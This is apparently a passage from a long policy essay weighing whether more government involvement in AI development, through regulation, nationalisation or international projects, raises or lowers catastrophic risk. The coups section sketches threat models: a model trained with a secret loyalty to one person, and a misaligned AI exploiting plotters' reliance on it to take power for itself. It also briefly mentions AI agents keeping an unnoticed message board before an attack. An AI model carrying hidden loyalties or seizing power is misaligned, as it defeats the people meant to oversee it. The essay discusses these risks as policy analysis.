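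Under Amodei's June plan, outside testers would check AI models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the others. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Fines would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. The rules would cover only models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time.

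In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
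3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, for example with safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further.

The largest change since June is that the government could step in before a release, so its power would extend to internal tests like the one behind the Hugging Face incident. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. In June he wrote that the most powerful systems might soon be more like weaponisable nuclear material than aircraft and could then need even stricter rules, but he did not want to write those rules in advance.

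### A waiting period between generations

Under the fourth principle, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models during the proposed 60 to 90 days. The table shows how many generations a company could build in a year if each took a fixed number of days of work and could not start until the previous model's waiting period had ended.

| Days of work per generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
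|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 73 | 19 | 6 | 4 |

Anthropic's 14 days would make little difference to a company that needs four months for each generation. A 90-day wait would slow even that company, but it would matter most if AI shortened the work to a few days, because a company could still build only about four generations a year. The wait would therefore slow companies more as AI sped up their research, without any official having to notice the change. METR reported in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, so some of this speedup has already happened.

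The table exaggerates the effect, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. A company might also release many small improvements, none "significantly" more capable than the last. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks even the longer waits are too short. According to Common Dreams, he says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The table partly supports him, since four generations a year could still be faster than today's pace if each generation were a large step.

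### OpenAI's limits on intelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want limits on how intelligent AI may become compared with people, because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became far too clever for anyone to follow. The limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

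OpenAI would measure intelligence partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Scores from two companies are comparable only if both use the same text. Later training can also make a model better at long tasks without improving its text prediction, which is a good reason for OpenAI to use other evaluations too, as it plans to. The company has promised to publish its perplexity figures over time.

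The post proposes shared industry standards. It doesn't call for a law or regulator, and it gives government no role in setting the limits, checking compliance or punishing violations. Amodei's fifth principle is similar in substance, but he would put it into law.

Without a government, OpenAI's plan faces both of the problems companies have when they try to slow down together. A competitor could ignore the limit, and an agreement to keep models below a certain level is close to what lawyers warn a court might call a restriction of output. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had earlier argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. A worldwide limit on intelligence would require less than that while only a few companies could reach it, but someone would still have to enforce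 it. Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, so he may yet give governments a role in it.

### What drug and nuclear regulation suggest

Supporters of regulation often point to drug regulation. In the early 1960s an American official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children in countries that had allowed it. But Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval system, and people die waiting for the ones that work. These deaths attract less attention because nobody can name the patients a drug would have saved.

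Nuclear power has a similar history. Strict rules made reactors safer but more expensive, which is one reason many countries built fewer of them and burned more coal. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mostly through air pollution. People dispute how much regulation contributed to the decline in reactor building, but rules that prevented a few reactor accidents could easily have caused more deaths than they avoided.

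Whether such a trade is acceptable depends on how much harm the delay causes and how much it prevents. Suppose a new AI model would save 400,000 lives a year through better medicine, and a safety test delays it by three months. The delay would lead to 100,000 deaths. The test is still worthwhile if it removes a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people, or a one-in-80,000 chance of one that would kill everybody. If the test catches only one dangerous model in ten, the danger has to be ten times as likely to justify the delay. A three-month test is therefore much easier to defend for a model that might help build a biological weapon than for a slightly better translation program.

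AI differs from drugs in ways that strengthen the case for strict rules. A bad drug harms the people who take it, and its maker can withdraw it, but a stolen model or an engineered virus would be much harder to recall. An AI model can also do damage before its release, whereas a drug is harmless while it is locked in a laboratory.

AI also differs from medicine in other ways that make regulation less promising. Drug regulators can give a medicine to thousands of patients and count how many recover. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to tell reliably how dangerous a model will become. They fear that approving individual models would give companies a stamp of approval to "continue dangerously", according to Common Dreams. Amodei has met part of this problem in Anthropic's voluntary rules. He writes that fixed requirements that turn out to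 matter little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A law would be much harder to correct than a company's own rules. A seven-year approval process would also be useless for models that are out of date within a year.

Amodei answers these difficulties by treating AI and its products differently. He wants stricter rules for frontier models, limited to a few severe dangers. For medicines AI may help discover, he worries more about regulators being too slow than about them missing a risk, and he would let them accept computer simulations in place of some trials. This division is sensible because a bad drug can't kill everyone. But it doesn't solve the problem of testing. Someone who thinks regulators can't recognise a dangerous model has reason to prefer a rule that needs less judgment, such as a fixed waiting period or a ban.

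### Companies that ask for regulation

AI companies can profit from the rules they request. A legal wait of 90 days would cost Anthropic less than a voluntary one, because its rivals would have to wait too. A company that already runs a large testing department can also meet a new testing rule more cheaply than a newcomer can. Anthropic has more to protect since it listed its shares, 11 days before the November essay. The listing raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

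The companies reply that the proposed rules would apply to them. Anthropic's thresholds exempt small developers, and Amodei would let the government block his own company's models. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Lawfare notes that start-ups doubt that revenue thresholds protect them from extra costs. A selfish motive also doesn't make a rule harmful. A brewery that wants the police to close illegal distilleries may be protecting its sales, but closing them may still prevent poisonings.

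A company's lobbying is better evidence of its position than its chief executive's writing. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill. The industry wrote that bill, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has since promised to make legislation based on his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to publicly support or oppose it. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have said they will make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects the administration to veto anything they pass.

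## The case that government involvement can raise the risk

Someone can accept that companies take too much risk with AI and still expect governments to make the danger worse. Governments have armies and police as well as money, and they could use an advanced AI system against foreign rivals or their own citizens. They could also regulate badly, or hide dangerous work from the people best able to criticise it.

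### A more hostile race

In an online exchange called *Should we nationalize AI development*, one reader suggested that the US government ban private companies from building AGI and hire their researchers into a single agency, which could spend more time on alignment. Another reader, Ryan, replied that a government would bring more money to the race and make it more hostile. He estimated that the federal government spends $6 trillion a year and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spends $0.2 trillion. By his figures, 4% of the federal budget would exceed Alphabet's entire spending.

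A company that loses the race loses customers, but a government may think its country's survival depends on winning. *Against racing to AGI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner saying this about superintelligence, which he expects to give its owner a decisive military advantage. A government that believed him might sabotage a rival's AI projects. Ryan compares this to American and Israeli interference with Iran's nuclear programme, and thinks such a race could end in violence.

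The encyclopedia entry *AI race* describes Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's model of AI races, in which each team can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. A team's "enmity" is 0 if it would be as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own, and 1 if it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

Suppose a rival is about to win with an AI that has a 90% chance of being safe. A team with an enmity of 0.1 would prefer to win itself only if its own AI were at least 81% likely to be safe (0.9 × 0.9). At an enmity of 0.8, that threshold falls to 18% (0.9 × 0.2). A race between two hostile governments could therefore be more dangerous than one among half a dozen less hostile companies.

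The reader who proposed the agency thought the government could avoid this by presenting it as a project for all humanity and inviting researchers from every country. Ryan answered that the US government's most prominent message about AI was that it wanted to stay ahead of China.

A better reply is that the rivalry exists no matter who builds the AI, and that only governments can negotiate an end to it. Companies also encourage the rivalry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes that big AI companies use competition with China to argue for state support and to portray any restraint on them as unpatriotic. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) adds that talk of an arms race makes a widely useful technology look like a contest that one country can win only if another loses.

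The objection is strongest against a national project whose purpose is to beat China. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* (2024) warns that such a project could lead China to speed up, and that the project's leaders might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even if they had a larger lead. An agency that only tests American models gives China much less reason to hurry.

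### How AI could make a coup easier

Anyone who seizes a country needs help from many people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection, because a leader would no longer need people who might refuse once AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials.

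"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone involved in training a model could give it a secret loyalty, which the model would keep when the army or civil service began to use it. Or a small group could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a takeover, break into computer networks and design new weapons.

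Elections, courts and protest all depend on people who can refuse orders. A court can rule that an order is illegal, but officials have to act on the ruling. An election removes a president only if people count the votes honestly and the security forces accept the result. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing, the chance that they all go along is about one in 23,000, compared with 82% if it needs only 20. Real plotters choose their accomplices and can survive some refusals, so the true difference is smaller, but the number of people they need still matters.

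This is a particular danger with governments because a head of state already commands the army and can order it to adopt AI for ordinary reasons. The essay *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues more generally against anyone holding such power. Its title refers to the ring in Tolkien's novels that corrupts anyone who uses it.

An AI-enabled coup could also lead to loss of control. A commenter on Davidson and his colleagues' work points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and couldn't easily use people to keep those systems in check. A misaligned AI would then have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself.

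Carlsmith doesn't think concentration of power is a strong objection to ordinary domestic regulation. An agency can tell developers to stop or continue without controlling any AI itself, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. He finds it harder to separate regulating AI from controlling it internationally. The United States would not want to show its most sensitive methods to inspectors who might be working for China, and there is no neutral body that both countries would trust.

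Davidson and his colleagues want governments to do more in some ways, such as requiring developers to check models for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and ensuring that no single official commands enough of it to carry out a coup. Their argument is therefore mainly about how governments obtain and use AI. A country that left its AI companies alone but gave its president an obedient robot army would be in great danger.

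### Officials who know too little

Ryan also objected that the government knew and cared much less about the danger of human extinction than leading AI companies did. An official who doesn't understand a technology may regulate the wrong feature of it, and a law is hard to change once companies and agencies have organised their work around it.

For example, a law might apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold in Amodei's June plan. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, then four years later a developer could match a model at that threshold with one sixty-fourth of the calculations. The law would not cover this new model, although the model would be just as dangerous as the ones that originally worried legislators. The law might also require expensive tests for larger models that had turned out to be harmless.

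Legislators can reduce this problem by letting an agency update the details. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify the models it regulates most strictly, and lets the European Commission change that threshold. But an agency with that freedom needs good experts, and its decisions are harder for voters to follow.

Another worry is that a law makes every company repeat the same mistake. If five companies choose their own safety tests, one may find a fault that the others miss, and the others can copy its method. This is less useful if one failure could kill everyone, because nobody would get a chance to learn from it. If each company's test has an independent 10% chance of missing a fatal fault in its own model, the chance that at least one company misses one is 41%. Variety then helps only if companies share what they find before anyone releases a dangerous model.

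The reader who suggested an agency thought governments were ignorant about AI rather than indifferent to it, and could hire people who understand it. Ryan agreed that his objection would weaken as more such people entered government. AI companies can also know too little about their own systems. OpenAI understood its agents better than any regulator did, but didn't notice their message board until after the attack on Hugging Face.

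### Rules that serve companies or officials

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was normal, because a company has a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while each customer loses too little to fight it. In the United States, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. From 1938 until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, the board admitted no new major airlines.

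US Vice President JD Vance applied this suspicion to AI in a February 2025 speech in Paris. He said that when a huge established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Capture can also take the form of subsidies and contracts. The AI Now Institute argues that supporting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country more competitive.

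Officials may also have their own aims. If a president can block a model, he can threaten to block one whose developer has criticised him. A government that owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest, because it could profit from approving a dangerous model. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, warns that federal involvement would bring "political gamesmanship" into the industry.

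It is less obvious that capture makes AI more dangerous. A rule that keeps out newcomers could raise prices for customers but also reduce the number of companies racing each other. Capture threatens safety more directly when companies persuade an agency to accept weak tests, or when a few protected companies become so powerful that nobody can restrain them.

The history of air travel also suggests keeping safety regulation separate from economic control. A different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, was responsible for safety, and its rules stayed in place when Congress abolished the controls on routes and fares. An AI regulator that judges only whether models are dangerous would have fewer favours to offer than one that also distributes contracts, computing power or permission to enter the market. Companies could still try to weaken its tests, so outsiders would need to see how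 it reached its decisions.

### Dangerous work in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI would make competitors race harder. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he writes that he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. If developers hide their most advanced systems, he expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether those systems are aligned, and an equally small group to decide which of those people's warnings to take seriously.

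Government involvement could make this group even more isolated. Kokotajlo expects the White House to bring in few outside experts, because each could leak secrets, and the president wouldn't have the technical knowledge to judge a safety case himself. An employee who tried to warn the public could also get into more trouble. A president who knew nothing about the project might respond to the warning by shutting it down, but one who had already agreed to keep it secret from China might first think the employee was a traitor.

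Kokotajlo's main historical comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, and a small group calculated that it would not. They could use well-understood physics, but nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals an AI will develop. The project also kept its work secret from Congress more successfully than from Stalin, who had spies inside it for years.

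Kokotajlo wants developers to publish a safety case and reveal what their best internal models can do, but not to publish their model weights, which terrorists could use. He also wants at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored access to those models, and thinks such measures could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for misalignment. He admits that his proposal would help some bad actors learn about new abilities sooner. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, publishing everyone's progress can also raise the risk among very hostile teams, because a team that sees a rival close behind has more reason to drop its precautions.

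Governments can also force disclosure, so the objection about secrecy applies mostly to military and intelligence projects. But the same government could require companies to report on their public models and also classify the most dangerous research, where outside criticism would be most useful.

### Different reasons for opposing the state

People who oppose government involvement in AI often want different things. Some fear state power itself. They might accept a law that makes companies disclose their risks, but they would resist a surveillance system or a secret military project even if it helped their country win.

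Others mainly fear losing the benefits of innovation. Adam Thierer writes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution produces similar calls for political control. The economist Tyler Cowen warns in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) that America's enemies won't slow down if its government does. NetChoice thinks America's greatest advantage over China is economic freedom, and argues that "we cannot out-nationalize a totalitarian state". These arguments bear on safety only if the countries that move ahead would be less careful, or if the lost innovations would have prevented a catastrophe.

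The US administration gives similar reasons. In Paris, Vance also said that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described AI as too important to smother in bureaucracy. But the administration uses state power against Chinese AI, so its objection seems to be to rules that slow American companies down.

Some safety advocates, including Ryan, would welcome a strong and competent regulator but don't trust the governments they have. Ryan thought most people worried about extinction wouldn't want to nationalise AI "at the moment", but that they could change their minds if government gained more experts or the balance with China shifted. A new president could also change their minds, since an advocate who trusts one administration with the power to block models may be horrified when the next one inherits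 it.

Politicians change sides even more easily. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) complains that people who called Democrats socialists during Joe Biden's presidency now support government ownership stakes in private companies. This example concerns party politics rather than safety advocates, but both cases show how much people's opinion of a power can depend on who will use it.

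Laws usually outlast the governments that pass them, so it makes sense to judge a new power by how several future governments might use it. If a careful administration would use it to cut the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points and a reckless one would use it to raise the risk by two, the power is worth creating only if careful administrations are in charge more than 40% of the time. An advocate who changes position after every election is probably giving too much weight to the current president, unless the most dangerous decisions will come during that president's term.

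### Companies can do the same things

Each of these dangers also arises with private companies. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Kokotajlo expects company leaders to hide their best systems too. He estimates that companies typically announce a new frontier ability three to nine months after it first exists, and thinks they would wait longer with AGI because they would fear a public backlash or a government shutdown.

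Altman warned his employees about private power in a memo covered by Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI*. He imagined one company building an AI so powerful that it could eliminate its competitors and control much of the economy. He called this outcome terrible, and preferred either an independent global authority or a single international laboratory. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) treats fear of private power as a reason for the state to take over. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and doesn't want to leave it in the hands of "oligarchs".

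A government can inspect a company, prosecute its executives or take it over, and it starts with far more military power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) therefore considers a private company less likely than a state project to gain control of the world. No higher authority has similar powers over a government. Other countries could threaten it with war or cut off its supply of chip-making equipment, but those measures are themselves dangerous.

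The same work-in-progress note also gives reasons to prefer a government. Company boards were not designed to govern political power, and a chief executive with an obedient superintelligence might outwit or ignore the board. Democracies have at least some experience of restraining powerful people. If a company came close to AGI, its government would probably intervene anyway, and a project that officials set up in a hurry could have fewer safeguards than one planned for years.

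A state project is therefore worse than private development only if it adds more competition from alarmed foreign rivals than it removes at home, or if courts, legislators and voters have a harder time controlling its leaders than the state has controlling companies. The second condition is easy to meet in a dictatorship. In a democracy, it depends on whether courts, legislators and voters can see what the project is doing and still have people willing to enforce their decisions.

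A regulator that builds no AI could still raise the risk through false reassurance, badly aimed rules or political favouritism. To show that regulation is worse than no regulation, an opponent would have to argue that these failures do more harm than the accidents that even a mediocre regulator would prevent.

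## How the effect depends on the form of involvement

More government involvement could mean a law that makes AI companies report accidents, or a decree that merges them into a national laboratory. Under the law, officials would learn what went wrong and the companies would stay in charge. The decree would end competition between American developers and give one president a great deal of power. Someone could easily want the law and fear the decree, so the form of government involvement may matter more than the amount.

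The table lists five forms of involvement, from least to most government control, with the likely effect of each. These are only tendencies, and a badly designed version of any form could have the opposite effect.

| Form | Rivalry | Theft of models | Concentration of power | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Little change | Little change | Slightly less, since outsiders learn more | Almost unchanged |
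| Testing and licensing | Less at home, little change abroad | Harder, if a licence requires good security | Somewhat more, for officials who can refuse a licence | Slower |
| Control through contracts and security rules | Possibly more abroad | Harder | More, mainly for the president and the armed forces | Faster or slower |
| One national project | Less at home, probably more abroad | Stronger defences, but stronger attacks | Much more | Faster if it pools chips, slower if it is bureaucratic |
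| An international project | Less among members, unclear with outsiders | Strong defences, but more people to watch | Less than in a national project | Faster at first, with more power to stop |

### Disclosure and licensing

Disclosure puts little burden on a company and hardly slows it. A report that described a security flaw could help spies, but the company could send it to an agency in confidence. The main benefit comes later, when a government that has read several years of incident reports is less likely to write a bad licensing law.

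This form of involvement is also the most likely to pass soon in the United States. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting and whistleblower protections might win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need about 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

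Licensing goes further because an official can block a model's release. It weakens rivalry at home, since a company gains less by skipping a test if it can't release the model without one. But tests have a fixed cost. If testing a model costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the test, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this objection to Amodei's legislative proposals, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He said the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them. Exempting small developers would address Sacks's objection but leave some of the models that worry these advocates outside the rules.

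A licensing law also needs a threshold for refusing a licence. Ackerman complains that Anthropic would have regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, as though smaller disasters were acceptable. The complaint is a little unfair, because ordinary criminal and liability law would still apply below the threshold, but it shows that a licence can appear to permit whatever it doesn't forbid.

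### Control without ownership

A government can gain a lot of control over AI companies without buying them. It might begin by placing an official in each laboratory, then require security clearances for researchers and permits for large training runs, and eventually take a seat on the board. People call this gradual process "soft nationalisation". Some expect the United States to prefer it to outright ownership, because several leading developers belong to companies worth trillions of dollars, and buying or seizing them would be expensive and provoke long legal battles.

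Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that the US government typically owns no part of weapons manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin, yet controls them more tightly than it does most private businesses. It is their main customer, it decides who may see their secrets, and it places its own employees in their factories. Under the Defense Production Act, it can also make a company fill government orders first.

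Other proposals would give the state some control over the resources AI companies need. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, the business professor Sung-jae Kim compares AI with hydroelectric power in the 1920s. Congress turned down Henry Ford's bid for a government dam in that decade and later put the region's power under a public body, the Tennessee Valley Authority. Advocates of this approach want government to help manage computing capacity and electricity. An agency that allocated both could directly set the pace of AI development. Kim also mentions "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk.

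The clearest benefit of soft nationalisation is protection against theft. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that China is stealing model weights from American companies, which would give it more extensive access to frontier models than the US government has. He suggests Congress could require companies to fix this before training more powerful models. Better security would also make a slower pace safer, because a careful developer can't use its lead for extra testing if a rival already has a copy of its model.

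The danger is that government control can grow without anyone deciding how much there should be. Each new requirement may look modest, and voters never get to accept or reject the whole. A company that depends on military contracts has a strong reason to build what the armed forces want, even if regulators would prefer it to slow down.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he compares this with the Covid pandemic, when American officials dismissed the threat until it was very close and Congress then spent more than 10% of national income within weeks. He doesn't necessarily expect literal nationalisation. The leading companies might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture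 with the government, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner's main claim is this forecast, but he also argues that a government project would be better than the alternatives. He thinks a private company probably can't protect its models from a determined Chinese intelligence service, and that both American leadership and safety would then depend on what China chose to do. In his view, only a government can provide strict vetting, constant monitoring and armed protection for data centres. He considers this almost enough by itself to justify the project.

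He also worries that a chief executive in command of a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He would rather rely on courts and a constitution that have lasted for centuries. He writes that the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably thinking of OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

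Aschenbrenner thinks events in the most dangerous period will move too fast for ordinary regulation. Officials might learn in the same week that a model's safety tests were ambiguous and that China had stolen its weights, and then have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He compares this to fighting a war. Competing companies would also need to coordinate before they could use any of their lead for safety work, while a single project could decide to do so on its own.

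He isn't confident that a government would handle this well. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full effort didn't begin until December 1941.

The argument about theft is convincing, but it supports government security more than it supports a single project, since a government could guard several companies. The argument about command depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse illegal orders, but AI-enabled coups would be dangerous because they need fewer such people. In December 2026 the United States had no such project and still relied on a voluntary accord, but the years Aschenbrenner named in his forecast have not yet arrived.

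### Should there be one Western project?

The research group Forethought examined the same question in December 2024 and reached a different tentative answer. It compared one Western AGI project with several and found it fairly clear that centralisation would reduce racing between Western developers and concentrate power, though the size of both effects was uncertain. It was unclear whether centralisation would increase or reduce racing with China and theft.

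A single project might not reduce racing within the West by much, because teams inside it can compete with each other and regulation could have restrained separate companies anyway. Competition also does some good, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

Merging all Western computing power into one project could increase the American lead over China, which would give the project more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the project.

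A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with. It would also be a more attractive target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. Forethought thinks centralisation is more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing model weights than to stop China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have even more reason to do so.

A single Western project would concentrate power more than several would, because no other Western developer would have the expertise to expose its wrongdoing and it would have less reason to sell its best models. It would probably also work more closely with the White House, since a president can pay attention to one project more easily than to five. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and ban the project from lobbying. But the project's leaders might ignore such rules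 once they were powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

Forethought concluded that it was very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad. Its best guess was "probably net bad", because of the concentration of power, but it called even this very uncertain. It held more firmly that nobody should be very confident that centralisation would be good.

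Forethought's guess depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose centralisation would remove a fifth of that risk but add three percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If the risk of losing control is 10%, centralisation removes only two points and makes the world more dangerous overall. If the risk is 40%, it removes eight points, well over the three it adds. Forethought put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people do, and said it hadn't modelled the trade-off. It also accepted that its guess would be wrong if several companies proved impossible to secure, or if China lacked the chips to speed up in response.

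Forethought doesn't accept that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit.

Its most useful conclusion is that whether there is one project or several matters less than whether the arrangement is a good or bad version of its kind. A central project could be limited to pretraining and safety testing, and required to share models nearly as good as its best with many companies. Separate companies could be required to get a central body's approval before training a much stronger model. These two arrangements are more like each other than like an unsupervised monopoly or an unregulated race.

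### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom proposes another alternative to nationalisation, which he calls "open global investment". One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments everywhere, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares. In one version, no country could own more than perhaps 20%. The US government would still set safety rules and could halt development until a company met them, but it would promise not to seize the company. To make the promise believable, the company could put data centres in several countries and let a group of those countries shut them down if the United States broke its word.

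Bostrom judges the options mainly by how many people they include, whether powerful people would have reason to accept them, and whether anyone could set them up in time. To compare how inclusive they are, he uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned AGI equally and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. So, globally, ownership of a national project would be more unequal than ownership of shares.

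This comparison is limited in scope. Within the United States, a national project would give each citizen one vote, while open investment would give a billionaire far more influence than a nurse. The coefficient also doesn't measure whether the owners would be careful.

On the second criterion, foreign investors would lose money if their governments sabotaged the company, and American investors would resist a seizure. Bostrom hopes this would make a reckless race slightly less likely. The model could also be set up quickly, because company law already exists and the present industry is fairly close to what he describes. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought it closer. A publicly funded project would take longer to set up, and one with staff from many countries, like the physics laboratory CERN, would have trouble keeping secrets.

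He calls open investment very imperfect and only tentatively prefers it to nationalisation. Rival countries might still build their own AGI, because owning shares would do little to reassure them if the United States refused to sell them its best models. Shareholders might also push for faster development, since they would collect the profits from an early success while everyone shared the risk.

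### An international project

Governments could also develop AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively calls this the most desirable feasible option. It uses as its model Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries built the first global satellite communications network. Each country's votes depended largely on how much it had invested.

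The United States would hold 52% of the votes and decide most questions alone. The other eight founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. Every founder could shut down the project's data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted model weights, which would make it hard for the United States to take the system for itself.

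Members would ban frontier training outside the project, giving it at least a short monopoly and so a chance to slow down at the most dangerous stage without a competitor overtaking it. The project would limit any one leader more than a purely American project would, but it would probably make decisions more slowly. A United Nations project would be more legitimate, but Forethought considers it less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock.

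Forethought thinks the first AGI project might in effect become a world government, in which case the project's internal rules would become the world's constitution. Forethought sees this as a reason to involve several democracies, which could resist a member that turned authoritarian, and to make the first set of rules temporary.

An international AGI project wouldn't have to control every kind of AI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, and leave companies free to build useful tools such as forecasting systems. That would make the plan more acceptable to industry, but it may not be technically possible to separate those abilities from the useful tools.

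The plan's greatest weakness is that China wouldn't be a founder. It could join later, but any country that kept training its own frontier models would lose access to AI-related trade. Chinese leaders might see this as an American monopoly with eight partner countries. The original Intelsat didn't prevent competition either, since the Soviet Union and its allies set up their own network, Intersputnik. Competition to build superintelligence could do harm, which competition between satellite networks did not.

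Forethought considered a single Western project probably harmful in 2024, but in 2026 it tentatively favours an international one. The later proposal limits the leading country much more strictly, which answers part of the earlier worry. But it still lists concentration of power as a drawback compared with well-regulated private companies, and its safeguards would have to constrain a government that holds 52% of the votes and half of the data centres.

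### The valley of doom

How a government uses any of these powers depends on what it believes about AI. Suppose officials at first regard AI as an ordinary industry. They may still slow it down because voters worry about jobs, fraud and their children's safety. Later, the officials realise that advanced AI could decide wars. They now put national security ahead of the voters' worries and fear that China will build advanced AI first, so they speed up development. Later still, they understand that an uncontrollable superintelligence would threaten them whoever built it, which gives them a reason to stop everyone, including themselves, from building it.

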